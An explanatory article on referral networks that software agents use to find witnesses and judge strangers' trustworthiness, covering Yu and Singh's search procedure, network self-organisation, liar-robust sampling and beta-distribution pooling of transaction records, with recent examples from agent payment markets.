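# Referral networks for finding trustworthy agents: how witnesses are found, and how their transaction records are combined

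## Who takes part in a referral, and what a witness reports

A referral network is a group of software agents that help one another judge strangers. An agent deciding whether to deal with a stranger asks agents it already knows, and each either reports its own dealings with the stranger or names another agent to ask. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting for different owners, developed most of the methods between 2000 and 2012.

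Suppose a small furniture maker's usual hinge supplier has closed, and a supplier it has never used offers a good price. The furniture maker's purchasing agent asks two agents it often trades with about the new supplier. The first has bought from the supplier ten times; eight orders arrived as agreed and two did not. The second has never bought there, but it refers the purchasing agent to a kitchen fitter's agent that buys hinges by the thousand. The kitchen fitter's agent reports twenty orders, nineteen of them good. The purchasing agent now has reports of thirty transactions in which it took no part.

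### The four roles

Bista, Dahal and colleagues (2013), in *Metrics for Computing Trust in a Multi-Agent Environment*, divide a referral network into a requesting agent, a target agent, witness agents and "the references". In the hinge case, the furniture maker's agent is the requester and the supplier is the target. A witness is an agent that has dealt directly with the target, so the first trading partner and the kitchen fitter's agent are both witnesses.

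Bista and colleagues seem to use "references" for the reports that travel back to the requester, which leaves no name for an agent that has never bought from the supplier but knows whom to ask. Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, two computer scientists at North Carolina State University, name this role in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*. An agent that receives a query checks whether the target is among its acquaintances. If it is, the agent returns what it knows. If not, it returns zero or more referrals and is called a referrer. In their small example, agent A wants to know about E and asks B, B refers A to D, and D has dealt with E. The referral chain is A → B → D, and only D has anything to report about E.

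An agent's role applies to a single query, so the referrer in one query may be a witness or the target in the next. Performing well and giving good referrals are also different skills. A firm that makes excellent hinges, for example, may be a poor guide to other hinge makers. In Yu and Singh's model, each agent therefore keeps two estimates for every acquaintance, one of how well it performs ("expertise") and one of how good its referrals are ("sociability").

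### The record, and who decides what a success is

A witness reports its record of transactions with the target as a pair of counts (s, u), where s is the number of successful transactions and u the number of unsuccessful ones. In the hinge case, the two witnesses have the records (8, 2) and (19, 1). The requester has never dealt with the supplier, so its own record is (0, 0).

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) define s and u precisely in *TRAVOS*, a trust model for agents that form temporary partnerships. Each transaction takes place under a contract, and its outcome is 1 if the target fulfils its obligations and 0 otherwise. The number of ones is s, and the number of zeros is u. The model assumes that the target has a fixed probability B of keeping each contract, so a target with B = 0.5 should break about half of its contracts. No one can observe B, so the requester estimates it from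 the record.

The agent on the other side of the deal judges each outcome, and Teacy and colleagues point out that the two sides may disagree about the same transaction. Suppose a supplier delivers hinges two days late. A kitchen fitter with a full storeroom would record a success, while a joiner with an idle workshop would record a failure. The supplier may think it did well, given the weather.

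In Yu and Singh's system, a human user grades each service from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, and each agent chooses two thresholds for interpreting the grades. Grades at or above the upper threshold count as evidence that the target is trustworthy, grades below the lower one count as evidence that it is untrustworthy, and grades in between count as neither. The simulations in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) set the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.1, so a service graded 0.5 counted in the target's favour. A request that got no reply was graded 0. Higher thresholds would have given the target a worse record for the same services.

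The right number of grades depends on the trade. In their 2018 review *Reputation assessment*, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues list systems with two grades, with five (from "Very bad" to "Very good") and with any number between −1 and 1. They also note that a delivery can be both punctual and rude, so a single grade mixes two things that a requester may value very differently. Teacy and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no outcome is a simplification, but such outcomes have stayed popular because a witness can report them as two whole numbers, which are easy to send and add.

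A record of (19, 1), meaning 19 successes and one failure, does not show whether the failure came first or last, or whether it was the only large order among the twenty. Teacy and colleagues partly address this by assuming that all the transactions in a record involve similar obligations, since an agent may be reliable at one service and careless at another. Timing matters because a target can build a good reputation and then start behaving badly. In 2002, Yu and Singh simulated an agent that answered every suitable query until its reputation was high, and then answered only one in four. The other agents remembered only its latest ten responses, so its earlier record soon stopped counting, and its reputation fell until no agent kept it as a regular contact.

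The requester sees only a witness's testimony, which is the record that the witness chooses to report. Teacy and colleagues use different symbols for the actual record and the testimony because a self-interested witness may have reason to misreport its figures. Yu and Singh let each agent decide whether to answer and whether to reveal its true ratings, but they require that any belief it passes on be formed solely from its own dealings. Otherwise, two agents could each base their view on the other's.

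### Own dealings, witnesses and public scores

A requester has three main ways to judge a target, and witnesses come second in order of preference. Its own dealings with the target are better evidence, because it applied its own standard of success and no witness had a chance to lie to it. Taylor and colleagues use "trust" only for judgements based on an agent's own dealings, and "reputation" for those that draw on the experience of several agents. But a requester can gain its own experience only by taking the risk of dealing with the target, and it has none with a stranger.

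Yu and Singh's agents ask witnesses only when they have too few earlier transactions with the target, or none. In Teacy and colleagues' model, the requester calculates how confident it can be given the amount of evidence in its own record, asks others only if that confidence is below a set minimum, and then adds their counts to its own. This approach looks safer when the requester's own record is short. If the furniture maker's first order goes wrong, one bad delivery should hardly override thirty transactions reported by others.

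The third way is to look up a score computed by a central body. In the early 2000s the auction site eBay let the parties to a sale rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and showed the sum over six months. A central score spares the requester any search, and it may be the only workable arrangement when agents cannot find one another. But Yu and Singh object that a reader cannot tell from the total whether the individual ratings are credible. They cite Paul Resnick and colleagues, who found that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. Raters must also give their ratings publicly, which probably discourages candour.

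Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, add that a seller with a high total can cheat a few customers and still have a positive score. Their model, FIRE, combines personal dealings, witness reports, the relationship between the parties (one company may own both agents, for instance) and references that the target itself supplies. These references are quick to obtain, which helps a newcomer who knows nobody, but the target picks the referees.

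A requester that uses witnesses combines their reports itself. It knows who reported what, and it can go back to a witness whose figures look odd or give that witness less weight next time. But it also has to find the witnesses and judge their honesty.

### Why a certificate of identity does not settle the matter

Digital certificates let an agent prove who it is and what it has permission to do, but a supplier with a valid certificate can still send bent hinges. *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* (Yu and Singh, 2000) calls such checks "hard security" and objects that they don't show whether a party will deliver good service.

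Huynh and colleagues trace the mismatch to what certificates were designed for. A login system protects a resource from its visitors by controlling which ones to admit. The furniture maker's agent is the visitor, and it needs protection from a provider that may perform badly. Some certificates include a statement about quality, such as a satisfied customer's endorsement, but Huynh and colleagues find these statements too vague to show what performance to expect.

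Identity still matters, because a record has to belong to someone. Yu and Singh observed in 2002 that a trader in an online market could misbehave, collect bad ratings and come back under a new name. A certificate that ties the trader to one lasting identity makes this harder, because the bad ratings stay attached to that identity. Evidence about the trader's conduct then has to come from the record.

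### From finding experts to finding witnesses

The first referral systems looked for people with expertise. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Searching Social Networks*, name two major ones, MINDS from 1987 and ReferralWeb from 1997. Kautz, Selman and Milewski (1996), in *Agent Amplified Communication*, studied how to find an expert inside a large organisation. Each user had a software agent that used records of email traffic to pass a request for expertise along the informal network of colleagues, much as an employee might suggest a colleague who used to work on the subject.

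Foner's (1997) *Yenta* did not rely on a single organisation or a central index. Its agents compared their users' mail and newsgroup articles and referred one another to agents with more similar material, which formed clusters whose users had common interests. Finding an expert was one of several uses, but the main aim was to introduce people to each other, including those who read discussions but never post. Foner simulated up to 1,000 agents.

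In all this work, the user wants to meet the person at the end of the chain. Yu and Singh's 2000 paper instead used referrals to find witnesses. Earlier models already let an agent judge another partly through witnesses, but Yu and Singh noted that one of these, by Michael Schillo and colleagues, did not describe how to find the witnesses, a serious gap in a market where the parties have probably never met. Their method follows referrals until the chain reaches the target, and takes the last agent before the target as the witness. In their example, A wants to know about an agent called Phoebe. One chain reaches Phoebe through B and another through C, D and E, so the witnesses are B and E.

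### Agents that pay strangers

For some years the question arose mostly in simulations, but by 2026 software agents were buying services from one another with real money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same research, 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The largest category was the use of AI models, followed by data and search services.

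The payments run over a protocol called x402. An agent requests a service, the server replies with a price and a payment address, and the agent's wallet pays and gains access, with no account or human approval. The buyer pays first, which Bista and colleagues had said tempts sellers to deliver less than the agreed quality.

Asking around is probably not worth the trouble for a two-cent purchase, since a single bad answer costs less than the search. It may be worthwhile for larger orders, for a service that an agent will call thousands of times, or where a wrong answer causes damage later. FintecDaily puts the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average. If nearly nine in ten are below ten cents, most of the money must be in the few larger ones.

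Agents built on language models also take on work that is harder to grade than a hinge. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, give the example of a request to analyse a dataset, write a report and generate figures. Two honest clients could easily disagree about whether such a report was a success. The paper wants agents to verify identities and evaluate past reputation before they cooperate. But the seller's model may change, and a record earned with one model is weak evidence about its replacement. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sensibly proposes that an agent's identity should include its model or software version along with evidence of past behaviour.

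Public scores have returned in this market too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where clients can leave feedback on agents. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer that bases a payment decision directly on such a score may put any amount of money at risk.

### The simplest case

Teacy and colleagues spell out when the furniture maker's agent may simply add up the reports and treat the thirty transactions as its own. The witnesses must report accurately. They must also be independent, so that the kitchen fitter's twenty orders don't include any of the trading partner's ten that the fitter only heard about. The supplier must treat all its customers alike, and the customers must mean the same thing by a success. Then the requester ends up with the same estimate, and the same confidence in it, as if it had made every purchase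 itself. There must also be enough transactions to support an estimate, since thirty orders are some guide to a supplier but a single order is very little.

Teacy and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold widely. A supplier may take more care over a customer it values, so that the kitchen fitter, who buys by the thousand, gets better treatment than a small workshop would. A witness with close ties to the supplier may overstate its reliability, and a competitor may understate it. Yu and Singh admitted in 2002 that their method did not fully protect against false ratings and relied on there being enough honest agents to outweigh the liars.

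## Finding witnesses by following referrals

Before the furniture maker's agent can add up any records, it has to find the agents that hold them, and an open market has no directory of who has bought from whom. Yu and Singh published a search procedure for this problem in 2002 and repeated it in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* in 2003, with a cap on the number of referrals in each reply. The search needs no central index because each agent consults only what it knows about its own contacts.

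### The procedure

Every agent keeps a short list of neighbours, which are the contacts it has found most useful. A search begins with them.

1. The requester asks its neighbours about the target.
2. A witness replies with its testimony.
3. A referrer replies with up to F referrals, each naming one of its own neighbours. F is the branching factor. An agent may also ignore the question.
4. The requester drops any referral to an agent it has already contacted, and any referral to an agent beyond the depth limit. It puts its question to the other agents named, and their replies take it back to step 2.

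An agent's depth is the length of the shortest path from the requester to that agent. The requester's neighbours have depth 1, and the agents they name have depth 2. Yu and Singh's simulations stop at depth 6. Limiting the depth saves effort, and they also cite Kautz, Selman and Milewski's finding that shorter referral chains are more likely to be fruitful and accurate.

The requester does all the asking itself. Yu and Singh point out that because referrals come back to the requester, it can decide whom to ask next and stop when it has enough information. In Gnutella, a file-sharing network of the same period, each computer forwarded a question to its own contacts, and the sender could not withdraw it.

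The requester records the referrals it accepts in a graph called a TrustNet. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from X to Y means X referred the requester to Y. The requester's first contacts with its neighbours also count as referrals. Because the requester drops referrals to agents it has already contacted, every agent in the graph has exactly one arrow pointing to it, and each witness's testimony is counted only once in the estimate. The arrows also show which referrers led to each witness, so the requester can credit or blame those referrers later.

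### A search among ten agents

Suppose the hinge market has ten agents: the requester R, the supplier T, and eight others. Five of the eight (A, C, G, H and J) have bought from T. R's neighbours are A and B, the branching factor is 2, and the depth limit is 3.

| Agent asked | Depth | Reply | What R does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a trading partner | 1 | testimony (8, 2) | records a witness |
| B, another trading partner | 1 | refers R to C and D | asks both |
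| C, the kitchen fitter's agent | 2 | testimony (19, 1) | records a witness |
| D, a joiner's agent | 2 | refers R to C and E | drops C, asks E |
| E, a shopfitter's agent | 3 | refers R to G | drops G, which is at depth 4 |

R has sent five questions, received five replies and found two witnesses. The witnesses' records cover thirty transactions in total. R's TrustNet has the arrows R → A, R → B, B → C, B → D and D → E.

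R has missed three witnesses. G is one step beyond the depth limit. J is a neighbour of B, but B could name only two agents and left J out. H is a neighbour of A, and A replied with testimony, so it gave no referrals.

Raising the depth limit to 4 would add G and take two more messages, and raising the branching factor to 3 would add J and take another two. Neither change would reach H. Under Yu and Singh's rule, an agent either reports or refers, but not both, so the search misses any witness that can be reached only through another witness. Letting witnesses give referrals along with their testimony would fix this but lengthen the search.

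R also depends heavily on B. If B had been offline, R would have found A and nobody else.

### What each agent remembers

An agent keeps track of a limited number of other agents, called its acquaintances. In the 2003 simulation, it could have at most 16, of which at most four were its neighbours. An agent sent questions only to its neighbours and named only neighbours in its referrals. From time to time, an agent promotes useful acquaintances to neighbours and demotes neighbours that have not been useful. After the search above, R might promote C, and its next search would then start from the kitchen fitter's own contacts.

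The limit on how many acquaintances an agent keeps affects who can act as a witness, because an agent answers a question about the target only if the target is still on its list. In a simulation with one seller among 100 agents, Yu and Singh found that after 10,000 queries about 46 of the other 99 had the seller as a neighbour if it gave good service, but only one did if it gave bad service. Buyers who drop a bad seller protect themselves, but a later requester may then find nobody to warn it, and the seller looks like a newcomer. Among 20 agents, a seller that turned bad kept a reputation of about −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, while among 100 agents its reputation drifted back to 0. Yu and Singh suggested a blacklist of bad sellers but left it for future work.

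In *Searching Social Networks*, where agents look for human experts, Yu and Singh give a rule for updating an acquaintance's scores for expertise (good service) and sociability (good referrals). The user rates the answer, and the rating changes the expertise score of the agent that answered and the sociability scores of the agents on the chain that led to it. The change in sociability halves with each step back along the chain. If E had given R a good answer, D would get full credit for naming E, and B would get half for naming D. A bad answer lowers the same scores, and scores fall faster than they rise. But if the agent at the end of the chain never answers, no scores on the chain fall, so a referrer can keep its score while sending requesters to agents that don't answer.

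Suppliers usually score low on sociability. *Emergent Properties of Referral Systems* (Yolum and Singh, 2003) models a market where suppliers and customers are separate groups. In this model, suppliers never ask questions or give referrals, so a referral chain ends when it reaches one. The hinge supplier does not buy from its rivals and has no reason to recommend them. The shopfitter's agent sells nothing that R wants, but it may know half the hinge buyers in the region. If R kept a single score for each agent, it would either drop the shopfitter's agent or keep asking suppliers for advice they can't give.

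To decide which neighbours to ask or name in a referral, an agent in Yu and Singh's system ranks them by a weighted average of their sociability and how well their expertise fits the question. Yu and Singh's earlier work had found that giving sociability some weight improved the network, but giving it too much did not.

### How many of the witnesses a search finds

In their 2003 simulation, Yu and Singh measured how much a requester misses. They placed 100 agents on a ring and linked each to four neighbours. In each cycle, a randomly chosen agent asked a question close to its own interests, and the agents gradually revised their lists of neighbours. Thirty agents gave false ratings of various kinds. Ten randomly chosen requesters then looked for witnesses to every other agent, with a depth limit of 6 and a branching factor of 4.

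At the start, a search found about 10% of the existing witnesses. After 15,000 cycles, or about 150 questions per agent, it found 50%. Searches with greater depth or a larger branching factor found more witnesses, but the extra testimony improved the requesters' estimates only slightly.

The ring explains much of the poor start. If each agent is linked to its four nearest agents, a six-step search can reach at most 24 of the other 99, however many referrals it follows. As agents replaced nearby neighbours with useful ones, their links began to cut across the ring, but searches still missed half the witnesses. Six steps with four referrals each could in principle cover a hundred agents many times over, so many referrals probably led to the same few agents. Witnesses that testified without giving referrals would have ended other branches early.

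Yu and Singh also tried their method on a network less artificial than a ring of identical-looking agents. It was based on real collaborations among 4,933 researchers who had published at two large AI conferences. Two researchers were neighbours if they had written a paper together, and the simulation added an equal number of random links to represent friendships. In the simulation, 287 of the researchers counted as experts in some topic.

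A researcher who asked only direct neighbours had a 14% chance of finding an expert in a topic they had published on. Referrals raised this to 57%. In topics the researcher had never published on, referrals raised the chance from 0.6% to 19%. Following referrals beyond five steps for familiar topics, or six for unfamiliar ones, brought almost no further gain, and Yu and Singh concluded that the remaining experts had no social connection to the researcher. The furniture maker's agent would probably see a similar drop in success if it asked its usual contacts about an insurer instead of a hinge supplier.

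### How choices of neighbours shape the network

Each agent chooses the neighbours that suit it, and together these choices determine where a search can go. The 2003 paper on emergent properties and its successor, *Engineering Self-Organizing Referral Networks for Trustworthy Service Selection* (Yolum and Singh, 2005), report simulations of 400 agents, of which 5% to 25% were suppliers and the rest customers. The customers searched for suppliers directly rather than for witnesses, but both kinds of search follow the same links.

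The simulations describe a question, and an agent's expertise, as lists of numbers with one number for each field of trade. If the question is (q₁, …, qₙ) and the expertise is (e₁, …, eₙ), the agent's capability for that question is

(q₁e₁ + … + qₙeₙ) / √(n(q₁² + … + qₙ²)).

Suppose there are four fields, and a question only about hinges is written as (1, 0, 0, 0). A supplier with expertise 0.9 in hinges and none in the other fields has a capability of 0.9 / √4 = 0.45. An agent answers if its expertise fits the question well enough, and otherwise it may give referrals.

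Yolum and Singh measure a network in two main ways. To find its *quality* for one agent, they divide every other agent's capability for that agent's interests by the number of steps needed to reach it. A supplier with capability 0.45 that is three steps away has a value of 0.15. They rank these values and take the one at a fixed place in the ranking (the eighth best, if each agent has four neighbours), then average the results over all agents. *Efficiency* is the number of good answers divided by the number of agents contacted. Quality is the more optimistic measure because it counts a supplier as reachable even though an agent on the path may not reply.

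They compared three rules for giving referrals: an agent names all its neighbours, only the most capable neighbour, or every neighbour whose capability exceeds a threshold.

Naming everyone gave the lowest quality, never above 0.085, because customers were close to a few suppliers and cut off from many others, even though they received good answers. Thresholds above 0.2 gave better quality than naming only the best neighbour. But in the 2005 results, the strictest thresholds, 0.4 and 0.5, were the least efficient, because customers received too few referrals to reach the suppliers nearby. The capability formula helps to explain this, since each supplier had expertise in only one of four fields, which caps its capability at 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rules out nearly everybody. Low thresholds produced about as many good answers as naming everyone and required contacting fewer agents.

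The rules for choosing neighbours did more serious damage. If customers always preferred the best suppliers, and there were more suppliers than places on a customer's list, each customer ended up with only suppliers as neighbours. Yolum and Singh call this a bipartite graph, because links run only between two groups, here customers and suppliers. Customers then can't get referrals from one another, and suppliers give none, so nobody hears of anyone new and the network stops changing. This is about the worst case for a requester looking for witnesses, because every agent it can ask is a supplier. The fewer links there are between customers, the closer a network is to this state.

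The opposite preference, choosing neighbours only for their sociability, failed too. Customers linked to one another and dropped the suppliers. The network split into separate parts, and customers in one part had no route to suppliers in another. A weighted average of the two scores avoided the bipartite outcome because some customers kept other customers as neighbours for their referrals.

Customers with similar interests also tended to choose the same neighbours, and a few agents became congested. The customers were content with their immediate neighbours, but the quality of the whole network did not rise to match. Yolum and Singh describe an extreme case in which two agents, each with room for only one neighbour, choose each other. Each may have made a good match, but neither can reach anybody else.

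An agent can keep its established position after it stops providing the service that earned it. Yolum and Singh, in *Self-Organizing Referral Networks*, rank agents by PageRank, Google's measure for web pages. An agent scores highly if high-scoring agents list it as a neighbour. They let a network of 400 agents settle, then swapped the expertise of the agents ranked 1st, 4th, 16th and 24th with that of four agents that had little.

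Where agents preferred sociable neighbours, the old expert ranked 4th fell to 18th and the one ranked 24th fell to 48th. Those ranked 1st and 16th barely moved, because other agents kept them as neighbours for their good referrals even though their service was now poor. The four new experts hardly rose. Where agents preferred expertise, all four old experts declined slowly. One new expert climbed, though not into the top ten, and another did not move because so few agents listed it as a neighbour that nobody referred anyone to it.

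A referrer can reasonably keep its place in this way, since it still gives good referrals. But this harms newcomers, because a new supplier that nobody lists has few customers, which leaves few witnesses for a later requester to find.

### The price of a wider search

The requester exchanges two messages with each agent it asks, a question and a reply. With four neighbours, a branching factor of 4 and a depth limit of 6, a search could reach 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 agents if no two referrals named the same one. Three quarters of them are at the last step. Reducing the branching factor to 2 with the same four neighbours cuts the total to 252. In a simulation of 100 agents, repeated referrals keep the number of agents asked small, but they would not do so in a market with millions of agents.

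Yu and Singh reduce the search effort by asking the most promising agents first. The requester, R, has weight 1. Each referral has a weight that reflects how relevant the referrer thinks the named agent is. An agent's weight is the sum, over all referrals to it, of the referrer's weight times the referral's weight. Suppose R gives B a weight of 0.6, B names C and D with weights of 0.5 each, and D names C with a weight of 0.4. D's weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. C's weight is 0.42, with 0.3 coming through B and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through D, so R should ask C next.

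The TrustNet procedure discards the second referral to C, but this calculation uses it. The expert search keeps such referrals unless they would create a loop. It stops at the first expert, and among the AI researchers it needed far fewer referrals per expert found. A requester that wants several witnesses can follow the same order but has to decide for itself when to stop.

*Budget Limited Trust-Aware Decision Making*, by Güneş, Norman and Tran-Thanh, considers a requester that must pay for reports on providers. The requester had 300 units to spend among 160 providers, of which only ten were honest. A transaction cost 3 units and a report on one provider cost 1. The requester did best when it spent about a tenth of its budget on some 30 reports and then dealt each time with the provider whose record looked best. It completed more successful transactions this way than a requester that bought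 no reports. When it instead chose providers at random, with better records raising a provider's odds of being chosen, it did worse than if it had bought no reports. The best share to spend on reports stayed near a tenth when the budget changed.

That figure probably does not carry over to referral networks. The reports came from a single honest source, and each summarised about 100 transactions but cost a third as much as one transaction. In the ten-agent example, R paid for five questions and got two records, and it could not know in advance which agents had them.

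### How many witnesses to ask

Deciding when to stop also depends on how many witnesses lie. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, calculate the number for a simple case. A population of N users includes l liars, who always report the opposite of what they believe. The requester picks q users at random, asks each whether a provider is good or bad, and goes by the majority. The probability that most of the q users are honest is

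Σ C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q), summed over every i greater than q/2,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and i is the number of honest users among those asked. The requester asks the smallest number of users that brings this probability up to a guarantee it has chosen. For 40 users the formula gives:

| Liars among 40 users | Users to ask for an 80% guarantee | Users to ask for a 95% guarantee |
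|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 16 | 13 | 25 |

With eight liars, a single user is honest with probability 0.8, which meets the lower guarantee. Three users have an honest majority with probability 0.90, and five with probability 0.95. Four users are less likely than three to have an honest majority, because a tie is not a majority. The number of users needed rises steeply as the liars approach half the population, and once they reach half, no number of users meets either guarantee.

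Sen and Sajja tested the method with 40 users and 100 tasks. Good providers performed at 0.8 on average and bad ones at 0.2, and 20 users got a rough view of each transaction. With a 95% guarantee, performance held steady up to about 16 liars and then fell. Sen and Sajja attribute the fall to the requester needing to ask more users than existed. But at that point, asking 25 of the 40 users still satisfies their formula, so something else probably contributed. Honest error may be one cause, since the formula counts every truthful user as correct, and a truthful user with a poor view of a provider may have misjudged it. Performance also fell when fewer users saw each transaction.

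The requester has to know roughly how many liars there are. When Sen and Sajja gave it an estimate that was too low, it asked too few users and chose worse providers. They argue that the method suits newcomers because it doesn't require a history with each witness.

The formula also assumes that the requester draws its witnesses at random, but a referral search finds agents that the requester's neighbours know. Fewer witnesses than the table lists may be enough if those neighbours know mostly honest agents, though even 25 may be too few if a dishonest neighbour names its accomplices.

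## Pooling the witnesses' records into one estimate

When the search ends, the furniture maker's agent has a handful of records of very different lengths. It must combine them into a single estimate of the chance that the supplier will keep its next contract. Two ways of doing this appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2002. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, added up the counts in the records and applied ordinary statistics, while Yu and Singh turned each witness's record into a belief and merged the beliefs.

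### From counts to a probability

Suppose the target keeps each contract with the same probability x, whatever happened before. A particular run of s successes and u failures then has probability xˢ(1 − x)ᵘ. The requester doesn't know x. Before it hears any evidence, it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its belief about x is a flat line of height 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, has the requester multiply the line by xˢ(1 − x)ᵘ and rescale the result so that the area underneath is 1 again:

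f(x) = xˢ(1 − x)ᵘ / ∫₀¹ yˢ(1 − y)ᵘ dy

This curve is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and u + 1. It is the flat line when the record is empty and a narrow hump around the target's success rate when the record is long.

The chance that the next transaction succeeds is the average of x under the curve. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the average is

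[(s + 1)! u! / (s + u + 2)!] × [(s + u + 1)! / (s! u!)] = (s + 1) / (s + u + 2).

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, a record of seven successes and one failure gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. They mistakenly call 0.8 the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, where the curve peaks. The curve's average is 0.8, which is the right figure for predicting the next transaction.

The added 1 and 2 come from the flat distribution assumed before any transactions are recorded. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, trace them to Laplace's rule of succession and explain that one good transaction is not enough to conclude that a bad one will never happen. A record of (1, 0) therefore gives 2/3 instead of 1, and the added numbers have less effect as the record grows.

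Jøsang and Ismail allow fractional reports, so a half-satisfied buyer can report (0.5, 0.5). They also let a large order count for more than a small one. If a transaction has weight w and the buyer rates it v on a scale from −1 to 1, the buyer reports s = w(1 + v)/2 and u = w(1 − v)/2. For example, an order with weight 4 and rating 0.5 adds (3, 1) to the record.

Systems built for language-model agents still use this arithmetic. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a shared service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings based on direct use get full weight, and those based on inspection alone get half. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the language model only counts good and bad events and cites the rounds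 where they happened. Ordinary code does the sums, and the agents don't share their counts. The agents in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) use witnesses, and keep separate beta curves for a peer's own conduct and for its reliability as a witness.

### Adding records or averaging estimates

To combine several witnesses, Jøsang and Ismail add all the successes and all the failures and apply the formula once to the totals, S and U:

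estimate = (S + 1) / (S + U + 2)

The order of the reports makes no difference, so the requester can update its totals as replies come in.

Suppose the furniture maker also needs drawer runners, and its agent finds three witnesses to a supplier of those.

| Witness | Record | Success rate | Estimate from this record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading partner's agent | (8, 2) | 0.80 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
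| Joiner's agent | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Kitchen fitter's agent | (40, 10) | 0.80 | 41/52 = 0.79 |
| All three pooled | (49, 12) | 0.80 | 50/63 = 0.79 |

A requester might instead average the three separate estimates, which gives 0.74. This is lower than the pooled estimate because the joiner's single transaction counts as much as the kitchen fitter's fifty. The joiner's report was entirely good, yet including it lowers the average from 0.77 to 0.74. Pooling correctly raises the estimate slightly, from 49/62 (0.790) to 50/63 (0.794).

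Averaging the plain success rates removes this problem but creates the opposite one. The three rates average 0.87, well above the 0.80 that the two more experienced witnesses observed, because one lucky order counts as much as fifty orders.

Pooling is itself a weighted average, as Teacy and colleagues point out, but its weights come from the amount of evidence. In the drawer-runner case, the estimate is (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8) / 63. Each witness's success rate is weighted by the number of transactions behind it, and the starting belief of 0.5 is weighted as two transactions.

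The requester must count the starting belief, which acts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, only once. If a hundred witnesses each report one success, the pooled record is 100 successes and no failures, and the estimate is 0.99. Averaging the witnesses' separate estimates gives 0.67, the same as the estimate from a single witness, because each one already includes the two imaginary transactions. Witnesses should therefore report counts and let the requester compute the estimate.

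A single report can strongly affect an agent's rating in the markets of 2026. *AgentValve* cites a measurement of the ERC-8004 feedback registries in which one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each of three blockchains. Under the beta estimate, by contrast, an agent with no record needs nine successes and no failures to score above 0.9.

### When pooled reports equal first-hand experience

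Teacy and colleagues name two of the conditions that let the requester treat witnesses' reports as its own dealings. Common Behaviour means that the target treats every partner alike, and Truth Telling means that testimony matches the record. They mention only in passing a third assumption, that witnesses judge success as the requester would. Independence raises separate difficulties.

In Cairn's simulations, which met the conditions for pooling, the final scores differed from the agents' true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Some agents answered correctly only part of the time, but both they and the reliable agents rated their peers truthfully and by the same rule.

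A supplier breaks Common Behaviour if it keeps 95% of its contracts with bulk buyers and 60% of those with small workshops. Suppose three bulk buyers together report (57, 3) to the agent of a furniture maker, which is a small workshop. The agent calculates 58/62, or 0.94, but the furniture maker's chance of a good delivery is 0.6. Asking more bulk buyers makes the agent more confident in the wrong value, because the curve narrows around it. How often this happens probably depends on the trade. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, give the example of an airline, which treats all its coach passengers alike because its performance depends on aircraft, lounges and staff training. A data service that runs one program for every caller is similar, but a workshop that decides each morning whose order to finish first can treat its customers differently.

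Truth Telling fails if the kitchen fitter's agent has a stake in a rival supplier and swaps its two figures, reporting (10, 40). The pooled record becomes (19, 42) and the estimate drops from 0.79 to 0.32. If the joiner's agent had swapped its figures instead, the estimate would have dropped only to 0.78. A witness can also invent transactions. If the kitchen fitter's agent claims (0, 500), the pooled estimate is 0.02, while the average of the three separate estimates is still 0.47. The best argument for averaging is that it caps the influence of any one witness, whereas plain pooling gives the most influence to whoever claims the most experience. Teacy and colleagues still pool the records but give less weight to witnesses whose past reports have proved inaccurate.

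The third assumption can fail even when every witness is honest. Suppose a data service replies to every call but gets a quarter of its answers wrong. A witness that counts any reply as a success reports (100, 0), and a witness that checks the answers reports (75, 25). The pooled estimate, 176/202 or 0.87, is too low for a requester that only needs a reply and too high for one that needs the right answer.

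ERC-8004 is prone to this problem because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains, each rating carries free-form tags for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate, and the values are not comparable across ratings. Cairn addresses the problem with a written scale, from 1.0 for a flawless interaction to 0.0 for a harmful one, which describes the behaviour that earns each score. A shared scale should bring raters' scores closer together, but some buyers will still mind a late delivery more than others.

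### Beliefs instead of counts

Yu and Singh considered the Bayesian approach and rejected it because it could not distinguish a lack of belief from disbelief. A requester that knows nothing about a supplier and one that knows the supplier fails half the time both arrive at 0.5. This objection holds against the single number but is weaker against the curve, which is flat for an empty record and a narrow hump for (50, 50).

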